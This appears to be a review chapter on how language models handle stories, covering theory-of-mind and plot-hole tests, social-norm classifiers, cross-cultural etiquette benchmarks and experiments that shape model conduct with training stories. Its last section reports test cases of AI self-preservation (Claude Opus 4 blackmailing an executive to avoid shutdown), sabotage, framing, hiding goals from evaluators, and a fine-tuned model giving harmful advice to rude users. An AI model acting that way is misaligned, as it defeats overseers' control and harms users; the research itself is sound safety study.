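This is good evidence that a very small model can learn some common sense about everyday things such as soup and bedtime. It is weaker evidence that the story form itself helps, because the training text was also much simpler than the web pages that general models learn from. A fairer test would compare the stories with equally simple text that isn't in story form. The common sense also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had already learned it from human writing.

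Eldan and Li also asked GPT-4 to grade each completion for grammar, creativity and consistency, as a teacher would. GPT-4 may favour stories that resemble its own. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) recommends a later dataset over TinyStories. The later dataset has more varied grammar but is still limited to fiction in simple language.

### Stories about false beliefs

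Many stories make sense only if the reader keeps track of what each character believes. In Charniak's story, Janet wants Jack to think badly of his paints. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe and want "theory of mind". The usual test for children is a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. Versions for language models often repeat this plot with different names and objects, so a model may learn the pattern and still be unable to follow a different story.

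*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates more varied plots. A language model first creates a setting with characters, rooms and objects. The program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. Each action has hand-written rules about who learns what, so the program can work out the answers to its questions without a language model.

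The following story adapts one of their examples. Anne, Beth and Charles are in a kitchen with an apple. Anne leaves. Beth salts the apple while Charles looks on, and Diane secretly watches on a security camera. Then Anne comes back.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does Anne know that the apple is salted? | No |
| Does Charles know? | Yes |
| Does Anne think that Charles knows? | No |
| Does Beth think that Diane knows? | No, although Diane does |

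Anne can't see the salt, so she learns nothing by coming back. If Beth had peeled the apple instead, Anne would have noticed.

ExploreToM also searches for plots that a chosen model finds difficult. It gives each unfinished plot a score and extends those with the lowest:

*f* = *g* + *α*(1 − *c*)

Here *g* is the share of questions about the plot that the model answers correctly, and *c* is the share of 50 random continuations that meet the researcher's requirements, such as having four characters. The weight *α* is 0.1. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly on one plot and half the continuations qualify, the score is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. If it answers 42% correctly on a second plot and all the continuations qualify, the score is 0.42 + 0 = 0.42. The program chooses the second plot because its score is lower.

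On the hardest types of plot, GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, answered 0%. These scores show that failures were easy to find, but they greatly overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary stories, because the program searched for plots that would make them fail. On a broader sample of questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on plots chosen to be hard for it and 68% on plots chosen to be hard for Llama.

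False beliefs may not have been the main problem either. GPT-4o answered 58% of questions correctly when the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% when the answer was the same for every character. Those questions require only keeping track of what has happened.

Sclar and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 79,700 of their questions and tried it on five existing tests.

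| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score, maximum 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gain transferred well to ToMi and Hi-ToM, but programs also generate the stories in those tests, using a smaller set of similar actions. The gain was much smaller on BigToM and OpenToM, and there was none on FANToM. The researchers attribute the FANToM result to the length of its texts, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while their training examples had at most 300. The model's score on a general test of knowledge and problem-solving fell slightly, from 69% to 67%.

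They also found that stories seldom require this skill by chance. When they generated plots at random, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. Training worked much better when more of the stories involved differing beliefs, so just adding more stories to a model's training may not help much.

Later studies disagree about how much it helps models to reason in writing before they answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models built to do this, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models that answered directly, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that several popular tests had shortcuts like those in the Story Cloze Test. With a cleaned set of stories, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason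 about them did better on unfamiliar tests than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Both results could be right, since the first concerns general training in reasoning and the second concerns training on the task itself.

### Longer stories and plot holes

The stories so far have been a few sentences or paragraphs long. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models could find contradictions in whole fairy tales and other short stories. They had a language model take a fact from the beginning of a story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. Then they joined the original beginning to the rewritten middle and end. For example, a miller who is blind at the start might later read a letter. People checked every contradiction, and half the stories in the test had no contradictions.

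| Reader | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1 (medium reasoning effort) | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o (reasoning in steps) | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 53% |
| English students | 76% | not tested |

Guessing would score about 50%, so even the best model was not far above chance on the longer stories. The human figure comes from nine undergraduates and 50 stories, and nobody measured how much worse people would do on the longer stories.

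The models made mistakes of common sense as well as memory. They treated a character's bluff or false kindness as a contradiction, miscounted how many characters were still alive, and flagged magic in fairy tales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction when a character tried on several suits after refusing to try on any one suit more than once. People rarely made mistakes like these, and mostly overlooked details. Giving o3-mini more time to reason raised its accuracy from 55% to 63%, but lowered its score for also locating the contradiction from 0.52 to 0.47.

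Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja also used their best detector on several models' summaries of fairy tales. It flagged at least 45% of each model's summaries, compared with 31% of the original tales. In one summary, a dragon goes into a year-long sleep and then chases the prince, because the scene in which his brothers wake him is missing. The detector was often wrong, though, so many of the flagged stories may have been fine.

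An earlier test, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), also found lower accuracy on longer texts. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim, and GPT-4o judged both correctly in 65.2% of pairs for single stories and 56.9% for whole collections. These figures come from only 69 and 51 pairs respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models miss. Some newer work measures contradictions in the stories that models write. *Lost in Stories* (2026) describes a test with 2,000 writing prompts, and *MUSE* (2026) applies it to writing systems based on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The score is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words. But writing consistently is a different skill from reading closely, and a model that contradicts itself in a story might still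 find the mistake if asked to look for it. The latest models have yet to be tested on whether they still mistake a bluff for a plot hole.

### What a score can show about understanding

Researchers still disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites one study in which GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children, and another arguing that the tests assume a consistency that models lack. The question is hard to settle partly because most tests record only the final answer. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) points out that this reveals little about how a model understood the story before answering.

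Changing the story gives better evidence. If a model can follow what the characters in the salted apple story know, its answer about Anne should change when Beth peels the apple instead, but not when Beth is renamed Fatima. A model that has learned only that people who leave the room don't know what happened while they were out would fail the first check. Passing many checks like these, on plots unlike those in its training, would be good evidence that a model can follow what characters know, however "understanding" is defined.

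Another option is to alter the model itself. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) identifies internal features associated with narrative and removes them. Removing these features lowered scores on a multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test and on questions about personal blog stories more than removing random features did, though the results varied between models and languages. This suggests that at least some models use what they have learned about stories when they choose an ending, which the original scores could not show.

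None of this measures moral judgement, which researchers test separately.

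## Comparisons of machine and human judgements of social norms

Researchers need examples with known answers to test whether a model judges behaviour as people do. Stories rarely supply them, because storytellers expect readers to recognise bad behaviour for themselves. The American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*, published in the magazine *Highlights*, is an exception. It shows two boys in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so researchers can label each action as acceptable or unacceptable according to which boy does it.

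### Goofus and Gallant

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus and Gallant* strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They labelled Gallant's actions normative and Goofus's non-normative. They fine-tuned BERT and other models on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. Twenty people also labelled sentences from the comic.

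| Judge | Agreed with the comic | Gallant's actions judged normative | Actions judged normative that were Gallant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no training on the comic | 61.4% | 38% | 73% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the comic | 90.8% | 89% | 93% |
| 20 people | 81.8% | 77% | 93% |

When people called an action normative, their judgement matched the comic's as often as the fine-tuned BERT's did. They did worse overall because they rejected nearly a quarter of Gallant's actions. They had been told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, which may explain some of these rejections. Most adults would approve of a boy who stops on his way home from school to pick up other people's litter, but many would also be surprised.

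BERT also had an advantage over people because it was trained on nearly 700 labelled sentences from the same comic. It could learn what the comic's writers consider good manners, including any opinions peculiar to them. Its score of 90.8% therefore shows how well it predicts the judgements of writers at a children's magazine. Someone who disagreed with those writers for good reasons would score lower, so scoring higher than people doesn't mean BERT has better moral judgement.

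### Plot ideas and science fiction

Frazier and colleagues also tested the models on behaviour from *Plotto*, a 1920s book of plot ideas for writers, and from fan-written plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Babylon 5*. In *Plotto*, for example, a man might forge a friend's name to escape his debts. Five online workers labelled each item.

| Source | BERT trained on the comic only | BERT trained further on the source | Always giving the commoner answer |
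|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 65.0% | 87.4% | about 62% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures. It makes the transfer look much less impressive, because on *Plotto* a program that called every plot point non-normative would have scored about as well as BERT did after training on the comic.

Training on the comic still helped BERT identify normative items in *Plotto*. Only about a quarter of the items were normative, but about half of those BERT labelled normative were, roughly twice the rate expected from random selection. Further training produced larger gains, but it requires people to label examples from each new source.

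The test items were also easier than the sources as a whole. Frazier and colleagues discarded any *Plotto* item on which more than one of the five workers dissented, and any science-fiction item on which even one did. This cut *Plotto* from 900 items to 555 and the science fiction from 800 to 445. People disagreed about the discarded items, which are the cases where a machine's judgement would matter most and the right answer is hardest to determine.

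### Steering a language model with the classifier

The classifier can also influence what a language model writes, besides serving as a prior for the agents in Clerk World. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 write sentences that continued a story, and penalised it during training whenever the classifier labelled a sentence non-normative. The share of sentences that online workers judged non-normative fell from 73% to 53% for *Plotto* and from 27% to 18% for science fiction.

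The share fell further, from 58% to 23%, for ROCStories, the corpus behind the Story Cloze Test. But the classifier trained on the comic had not transferred well to those stories, so Peng and colleagues trained a new one on fresh labels. The poor transfer is a little surprising, because both the comic and ROCStories are about ordinary life. The *Plotto* and ROCStories results also rest on only about 50 sentences from each version of the model.

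Peng and colleagues' examples of normative sentences written by GPT-2 include "He then makes a generous and appropriate sacrifice." The sentence is normative, but it doesn't say what he did. A model might learn to satisfy a classifier by praising conduct without describing it.

### Rules of thumb for everyday situations

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 social rules for 104,000 situations. Online workers wrote the rules that each situation brought to mind, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5 am", as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. This avoids some of the reporting bias in ordinary stories. It also allows several rules per situation, whereas a comic with two characters gives only one verdict on each action. The situations came from advice columns, ROCStories and two Reddit forums where people confess things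 or ask whether they were in the wrong.

A situation can involve conflicting rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that it is unacceptable to injure someone, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge. These rules do not settle whether the punch was justified. Workers also recorded how many people would probably agree with each rule, how much social pressure there was to follow it, and whether the action was legal.

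Forbes and colleagues trained several language models to write rules for new situations. Human judges gave the best model, T5, an average of about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance. Copying a rule from the most similar situation in the training data scored 2.0, and picking a rule at random scored about 1.2.

The models did much worse when they had to write a rule with a specified level of public agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect, T5 scored 0.40 and randomly picked rules scored 0.41. The models could write a rule that suited the situation, but they showed no sign of being able to control how many people would accept it. This is quite a serious gap if a norm is defined as a shared expectation.

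### Moral Stories

In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) used rules from *Social Chemistry 101* as prompts for 12,000 short stories. Each has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, an acceptable action and its consequence, and an unacceptable action and its consequence. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. If he walks her on the leash for an hour, she flops on the floor exhausted, but if he lets her run loose, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

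Both actions achieve what James wants, so a model can't distinguish them by whether they work. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and tested it on norms unlike those in its training data.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The action | 84% |
| The action and the norm | 92% |
| The action, norm, situation and intention | 93% |
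| All of these and the consequence | 99% |

The model did better when it was given the norm, which suggests that it could apply a rule to a case. The 99% result is less meaningful because workers tended to give good actions happy consequences and bad actions unhappy ones, so the model could get the answer from whether the last sentence was happy or unhappy. Riedl had hoped that machines would learn right from wrong from stories in which villains get what they deserve, but a model that relies on this pattern would classify any theft that turned out well as good.

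Emelin and colleagues also asked models to write an action that would achieve the character's goal while respecting the norm. Judges found that 69% of the actions from the basic model respected it. The model wrote that James made sure to take his collie on long walks, but didn't mention a leash.

The researchers then had the model write several possible actions and used a classifier to choose the best one. They predicted what would happen next and used that prediction to generate new actions. This raised the figure to 92%, and in the new action James bought a leash. Predicting consequences seems to help a model find acceptable actions, even though it also gives a classifier an easy shortcut.

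### The morals of fables

Fables state a lesson that the reader can check against the story. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 mostly Western fables and asked models to choose each one's moral from five options. In one fable, a crane puts her head down a wolf's throat to remove a bone for a promised reward. The wolf then tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The right moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." One wrong option is "Desperation can turn foes into allies", which fits the beginning of the story but not the end.

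In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced the right moral with "None of the other options", which became the correct answer. In a third, they showed the models one moral at a time and asked whether it was true of the fable. The last column below gives the share of each model's wrong choices in the second version that it rejected in the third.

| Model | Original test | "None of the other options" | Wrong choices it had rejected |
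|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 17.3% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 30.1% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 29.3% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 25.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 12.5% | 30% |

Guessing would score 20% on the first two versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the original test, but did slightly worse than chance when the right moral was missing. It usually chose a wrong moral instead, and in 38% of those cases it had already judged that moral to be false. Marcuzzo and colleagues suspect that models tend not to reject every option offered. That would be a problem for anyone who asks a model which of several bad actions is acceptable.

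Memory probably also helped the models, since most of them will have been trained on Aesop's fables. Changing the animals barely affected GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.2%. When the researchers also inserted misleading adjectives and empty statements such as "A fact is a fact", accuracy fell to 71.7%. The model sometimes chose a moral that matched the empty statement. These models date from early 2025 or before, so such changes may affect newer ones less.

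Choosing the right moral for a fable is closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgement. The lesson of the wolf and the crane, for example, is advice on whom to work for, and someone could understand it and still cheat a person who helped them. The researchers also updated some of Aesop's morals that reflected outdated values, so not all the answers are his.

### Etiquette in 75 countries

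Nearly all the material so far comes from North America. Forbes and colleagues limited their rules to the norms of English-speaking North America, and 98.5% of the people who wrote *Moral Stories* lived in the United States. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) tested models on manners elsewhere. They started from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide based on interviews with people from many communities, and used GPT-4 to turn its advice into 2,633 very short stories set in 75 countries.

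In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The researchers ask the model whether this is acceptable. According to the guide, it is not acceptable in Egypt, because leaving a little food shows appreciation and signals that there was plenty. The story never names the country, so the researchers could control how much information they gave the model.

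| Information given with the story | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 51–56% | not tested |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The specific rule | 82–88% | 95.6% |

The three possible answers were yes, no and neutral, so guessing would score about 33%. The models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from a group of African and Islamic countries. They were also better at identifying acceptable behaviour than violations. GPT-4 had the top score when given the rule, though it had an advantage because it had also written the stories.

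The figures for people come from very small groups. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories while able to see the rule. For the middle row, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country. The figures still show that people can usually work out the right answer about their own country from a vague hint. An Egyptian's score on Mexican stories would be a fairer comparison with a model that is supposed to know about every country, and it would presumably be lower.

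Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers. In a Mexican story, Alex offers part of his lunch to a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Most people would call this acceptable, but the test's answer is "neutral", because the rule attached to the story is about complimenting the food. Without the rule, "acceptable" seems no worse an answer. Even with the rule, the best models averaged 42% on neutral stories, compared with 98% for people.

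### Folk tales from different cultures

Folk tales are an obvious place to look for a culture's values, since adults have long used them to teach children. Most earlier research covered European tales, so Wu, Wang and Mihalcea (2023), in *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales*, compared tales across cultures on a large scale. They treated the tales as both an influence on a culture's norms and a reflection of them.

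The values in folk tales overlap a good deal between regions and differ mainly in emphasis. This makes the tales promising for teaching a machine values that most societies share, such as caring for others, but less useful for teaching what sets one society apart. For example, a machine could learn from tales all over the world that guests should be grateful, but it would still need to learn whether guests in Cairo show gratitude by finishing their rice.

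Translation is also a difficulty, because a translator who chooses between "obedient" and "good" to describe a daughter in a fairy tale is choosing which value the tale expresses. This matters even for neighbouring traditions, such as the German, Italian and Portuguese ones that *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales* (2024) compares.

### Sameness in machine-written stories

Language models can now write stories for any country, which would be a cheap way to fill the gaps. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) is based on 11,800 stories requested from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed to match the country.

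The typical American story was about a woman who returns from the city to her small home town. The town has a problem, such as a developer who wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event that revives local pride and decides to stay. In Norwegian stories, the heroine is more likely to meet spirits in the forest, but she too usually saves the village by bringing people together. In one story from Ghana, the protagonist organises a festival because young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the traditional dances.

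The details varied more than the plots. Norwegian stories had fjords, and Palestinian stories almost always had an olive tree. Some Indian protagonists wanted to leave their village for an education, though many later came back. Romance was almost absent, and characters tended to resolve conflicts by reconnecting with tradition.

Rettberg and Wigers describe this as a bias in plot, which a check for offensive stereotypes would miss. The bias also matters for norms, because a model trained on these stories would learn that people all over the world solve their problems by reviving traditions, and the stories contain few examples of someone who was right to break with one. Aydin and colleagues' proposal to have existing models rewrite the training text could spread this lesson widely.

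The study used one small model and one English prompt, and had not yet been peer reviewed. A plain request for a story tends to produce a model's default, and Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge that more careful prompting gives better results. They did not read all 11,800 stories. They based their account of the plots on a close reading of the stories for four nationalities and samples from many others, so they can't say exactly what share follow the pattern. They also didn't ask people in the 236 countries to write stories to the same brief, and those stories might also have included some festivals.

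In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) found a similar lack of variety when models interpret stories instead of writing them. They compared morals that people had written for stories in 14 combinations of language and culture with morals from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. The models' morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and human judges preferred the models' versions, but these varied much less across languages.

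Ratings of single answers would not have revealed this. Each moral may seem wise on its own, and the loss of variety shows only when someone compares the morals across languages. The same is probably true of the story about the festival in Ghana, which is pleasant if it is the only one you read.

### Substituting stories from other cultures

Frazier and colleagues give a standard reply to the charge that models trained on American stories are culturally biased. They say that their models reflect American norms only because the comic they were trained on does, and that anyone could retrain them on labelled stories from another society. Peng and colleagues are more cautious, and say they can't be sure their results would hold with other sources.

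*NormAd* offers the reply some support. Models did far better when given the specific local rule than when given only the country's name, so much of their difficulty seems to be missing knowledge, which the right material could supply. But Rao and colleagues gave the models a rule in plain words. A model learning from stories would first have to work out the rule, and few stories mention details such as which hand a character used to pass the bread.

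Finding suitable stories is also harder than the reply suggests. *Goofus & Gallant* is useful because a magazine spent decades producing paired examples of behaviour labelled good and bad, and its publisher let researchers use them. Marcuzzo and colleagues used mostly Western fables because English-language fables with verified morals were easier to find. Folk tales exist everywhere, but they are often old, and someone has to decide which of their lessons still apply. A language model asked to write the missing stories might produce the same story about a small-town festival for 236 nationalities, changing only the national details.

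The reply also assumes that each society has one set of norms to learn. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant view in each country and leaves out differences between regions and classes. Frazier and colleagues discarded more than a third of their *Plotto* and science-fiction items because American workers disagreed about them. People in Japan or Nigeria would presumably disagree about a local version of the comic too, and a classifier trained on it would learn the opinions of whoever wrote the strip.

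The reply could be tested directly by training the same model on comparable stories from two societies and comparing each version's judgements with those of people from both societies. If substitution works, each version should agree more with the society its stories came from, especially on questions where the two societies differ. None of these studies included that experiment, and even a successful result would not answer the is-ought objection.

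## Experiments that change a language model's conduct with stories

Researchers test whether stories affect a model's conduct as well as its judgements by training copies of the model on different text and comparing how the copies behave. Several groups have tested ideas similar to Aydin and colleagues' proposal to build values into a model's earliest training text.

### The blackmail test and the fallback hypothesis

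Much of this work responds to a test in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario. An AI system monitors the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It learns from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown.

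Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Training meant to make the model behave well had accidentally encouraged this behaviour.
- Training for other skills had produced it as a side effect.
- Safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, favour the third. Nearly all the safety training for that generation of Claude models consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test lets the model send emails and act on its own. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by acting like an AI character from its pretraining text. Many of those characters come from science fiction and behave badly.

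Suppose developers train a restaurant's AI assistant only to answer customers politely. They then give it control of the restaurant's email, where it reads that the manager plans to replace it. Its customer-service training doesn't cover this situation, but its pretraining text contains many stories about machines in the same position.

In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Its misalignment rate, the share of test runs in which a model does something its developers count as harmful or unauthorised, was much higher when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that some of the safety training applied to the character called Claude and not to AI characters in general. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the different name can't account for all of the misalignment.

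In public, Anthropic was more specific about the cause. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributes the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research has little to do with this claim. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The objection seems fair for the name test, which suggests the model behaves worse when it moves away from the Claude character. The test doesn't show which texts taught the model the alternative.

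### Changing what a model reads about AI

A more direct test is to change the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or evil machines, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1% machine-written documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

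The added documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The misaligned option always had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

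Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks. The added documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The last column shows this share after further training on chats and on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
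|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on the textbook questions. This is good evidence that text about AI can influence what a model chooses when it has to answer as an AI. But the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalisation, since they cover the same kinds of risk and come from the same question writer.

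The 45% for ordinary text is harder to interpret than the 9%, which guessing can't explain. Guessing would score 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most inclined to choose an option because of its position, so its score may reflect guessing as much as a leaning towards misconduct.

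The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model, but further training reduced the gap from 36 percentage points to 22. With an instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the gap after further training was 25 points.

After further training, the model that had read documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model, 27% of the time against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the same kind of document only near the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 67% to 74% of the time, and still did so about 45% of the time after further training. The order in which a model reads its training documents seems to matter,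 but nobody has explained why.

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind and could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the smaller differences.

Their own comparison also shows that pretraining on such documents isn't the only way to get a low score. OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 15% without the added documents, close to the 13% of the best model in the last column of the table. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show which method is more effective.

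### When fiction about good AI did little

The result most relevant to stories is negative. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections made up entirely of fiction, again adding them near the end of pretraining. The first had 5,219 public-domain works, rewritten to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol.

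Both did much worse than the mixture of articles and other documents. Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- The other documents described the same dangers as the test questions, while most of the fiction was about something else.
- Fiction spends much of its length on scenery, plot and other characters.
- A model this small may be unable to apply an example of everyday kindness to a decision about its own shutdown.

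The second reason looks plausible because the rewritten works averaged about 169,000 tokens, as long as a substantial novel, and the AI was often a minor character. When a model is trained on *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI character added, most of the text it learns to predict is still about the river, the raft and the people.

One result hinted that the model had learned something from the second collection. When the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories, it chose the misaligned option less often than a model trained on unfiltered text. But they had also removed most other text about AI from its training data, which lowers the rate even without the stories, so the comparison can't isolate the stories' effect.

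### Anthropic's stories about a well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction, using larger models and shorter stories. They gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The prompt then introduced a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the constitution, and the model wrote the story. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail or any of the other test scenarios.

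The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on a general set of chats. They trained a second copy on only the chats. The copy trained on the stories had a significantly lower misalignment rate on the test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

A later experiment used about 12,000 stories, totalling 30 million tokens, that also narrated the character's reasons and inner state. Many described only a difficult conversation with a user. The character might set a boundary, deal with its own self-criticism or stay calm while someone was angry with it. Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that models learn about characters largely from human psychology, so a character with good mental health should behave as a healthy person would.

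Adding these stories to the existing training documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on those documents alone. A model that misbehaved in 30% of runs, for example, would misbehave in 10% to 23% after a reduction of that size.

It is unclear whether describing the character's inner life caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the stories' focus on psychological health matters, but they acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the model improved simply because it was trained on more text. The researchers found elsewhere that blackmail kept falling as they added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. A fairer test would compare the 12,000 stories with versions that leave out the narration about reasons and feelings, keeping the total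 amount of text the same.

The most quotable figure from this work, a fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, comes from a different experiment. It combined stories about well-behaved AI with a large set of documents about the constitution, including imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the rate from over 60% to 25%. Both experiments mixed stories with other material, so neither result can show how much the stories contributed.

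The documents about the constitution seem to have taught the models more than its wording. Models that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character, which fits their account of the name test. If so, training a model to describe Claude's values correctly won't guarantee that it acts on them when it is playing someone else.

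### Stories with no AI in them

Both groups assumed that the characters they should change were AIs. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, tested whether a model's assistant character (the helpful persona it takes on with users) would also pick up habits from human characters.

The first experiment used stories in which someone seeks everyday advice, such as how to plan a trip or do a household repair. In most, the adviser is helpful throughout. In a few, the person seeking advice starts insulting the adviser, who stays friendly but begins giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, each presented as the model's answer to a user's request for a story. They then had another AI model play a user asking the fine-tuned model for advice on new subjects.

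After training on a set with only 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. The rate with rude users was 0.9% when all the stories were harmless, and 0.3% without story training. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the model first gave safe advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user was rude.

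Riedl's point that few stories have antiheroes is less reassuring after this experiment, in which 1.7% of the stories were enough to change the model's conduct. However, 100 stories showed the same sabotage in response to the same provocation, which gave the model a consistent pattern to learn. In real fiction, only some advisers take revenge on rude clients, so the pattern is less consistent.

The second experiment is closer to Riedl's idea that stories convey values without stating them. The helper in these stories always gives good advice and never expresses a preference, and only the narration differs. One helper's fingers reach eagerly for the keyboard when a colleague mentions a spreadsheet, while another's pause over the keys. Two other models removed any story whose narration stated the preference outright.

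The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between two tasks. The table gives the average probability of each choice. None of the stories involved the tasks in the last column.

| Stories used in training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
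| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model had turned descriptions of people's hands and posture into stated choices of its own. It also applied the preference to related tasks, though the stories in the last row had little effect there. The test recorded only which task the model said it would choose, so it doesn't show whether a model that dislikes spreadsheets would do worse work on them.

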